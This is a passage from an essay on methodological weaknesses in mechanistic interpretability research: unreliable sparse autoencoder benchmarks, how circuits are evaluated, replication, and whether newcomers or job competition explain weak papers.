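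Korznikov and colleagues used a harsher baseline. They fixed part of each SAE at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing a model's output. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. The baseline experiment shows that a good score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found real features. It doesn't prove that ordinary SAEs find nothing real, because the partly random ones could still learn a good deal.

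The scores researchers use to compare SAEs can be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six measures in the field's standard test suite and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, both gave worse scores the longer an SAE trained. One averaged 0.094 on a well-known SAE, but two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, so a new design would have to score almost twice as high to show a real improvement. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each from different random starting points. On several measures, a different design scored best each time, so an improvement reported from a single run could be due to chance.

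Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and reached a more moderate conclusion. Results often differed because the studies used different tasks, data and baselines. In one test of methods for controlling which language a model writes in, a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5 and an SAE version scored 42.3. But the two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the SAE may not have caused the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues think SAEs remain useful for exploring a model when researchers aren't looking for a particular concept.

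### Replication and method beyond SAEs

Circuit research has similar problems. A circuit is a small part of a network thought to carry out a task, and researchers usually test one by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the answers change. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang (2026) examined a model's right and wrong answers separately. On a standard task in which the language model GPT-2 Small must name the right person, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

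An overall score can hide this. If a model is right 95% of the time, a circuit that matches 98% of its correct answers and 25% of its errors agrees with it on

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 25% ≈ 94% of prompts.

The circuit looks excellent, but it does not explain why the model makes most of its mistakes.

Direct evidence on replication is scarce. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that reruns interpretability research from its code. One human-written project lacked the code for training its probes, and another contained a notebook file that would not open properly. The most common mismatch between results and conclusions was a missing test of statistical significance. AI agents produced some of the research, and some runs failed because software packages were missing, so the failure rate is weak evidence about human researchers' papers.

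Several reviews of research methods find the same weaknesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) criticises missing baselines and measures that researchers can't compare across methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) reports that papers make causal claims without a section on the assumptions behind them. Its first sample was ten hand-picked papers, and a later check of 30 used only abstracts and metadata, so the results don't show how common the problem is. More importantly, none of these reviews measures whether papers have become worse over time.

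### Evidence that newcomers did good work

Many newcomers publish peer-reviewed papers, even at top conferences, as Nanda's stream shows. Figures from MATS's 2025 alumni survey imply that about 35 of 106 respondents (33%) had a paper at a top conference. That share covers every research area and, like the survey's other results, is probably too high for alumni in general. The respondents also included recent fellows who'd had little time to publish.

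Conference acceptance is only moderate evidence of a paper's quality. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which a second group of reviewers would have rejected half of the papers chosen for special attention. He also warns that a famous co-author does not guarantee quality, and suspects that at least one of his own recent papers is substantially false.

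Whether others use the work is a better test, and many people use the software that Joseph Bloom maintained. Evidence that frontier labs adopted fellows' methods is less direct. Andy Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic later used the same basic technique in an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The technique is older than Arditi's paper, so Anthropic may not have taken the idea from it, but the fellows were working on something a lab found useful.

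Newcomers have also helped expose the field's weak methods. One example is the audit by Chanin, who lists MATS among his affiliations. The most reliable measure in his audit was based on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected for a paper with a negative result.

### A crowded job market or a young field?

Competition for jobs could explain hurried papers, missing baselines and small improvements reported from a single run. But these problems are also common in a young field where researchers haven't agreed on how to test their claims.

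The history favours the second explanation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites a 2018 paper, published several years before the fellowships expanded, on explanations that look right but fail basic checks. It also describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws a parallel with neuroscience, where a standard brain-scan analysis once found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Some interpretability methods likewise produce an explanation for a network that contains no relevant mechanism. Salaried researchers at Google DeepMind made similar mistakes in their early work on SAE scores.

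Job competition may still have lowered research standards. To find out, reviewers could take papers by job seekers and by people with permanent posts, hide the authors' names, and check each paper for a fair baseline, several random seeds and code that reproduces the main result. They would need papers on similar topics from before and after competition increased. Comparing the two groups in a single period would not be enough, because job seekers are usually less experienced and might make more mistakes in any job market.

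The hypothetical figures below show the share of papers without a fair baseline.

| Authors | Before competition increased | Afterwards: young field only | Afterwards: job pressure too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Job seekers | 35% | 35% | 55% |

If the field's youth were the only cause, the gap between the groups would stay at five points, and both rates might fall as methods improved. The gap would widen, in this example to 25 points, if job pressure also mattered. The reviewers should also compare fellows who had the same mentor in different years, in case the newer fellows had less supervision.

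Reliably detecting even a change this large would take about 175 papers in each group and period, or 700 in total. That is five times the number of SAE studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed, so the comparison would also have to cover other interpretability methods. AI agents could do much of the checking by rerunning the papers' code.
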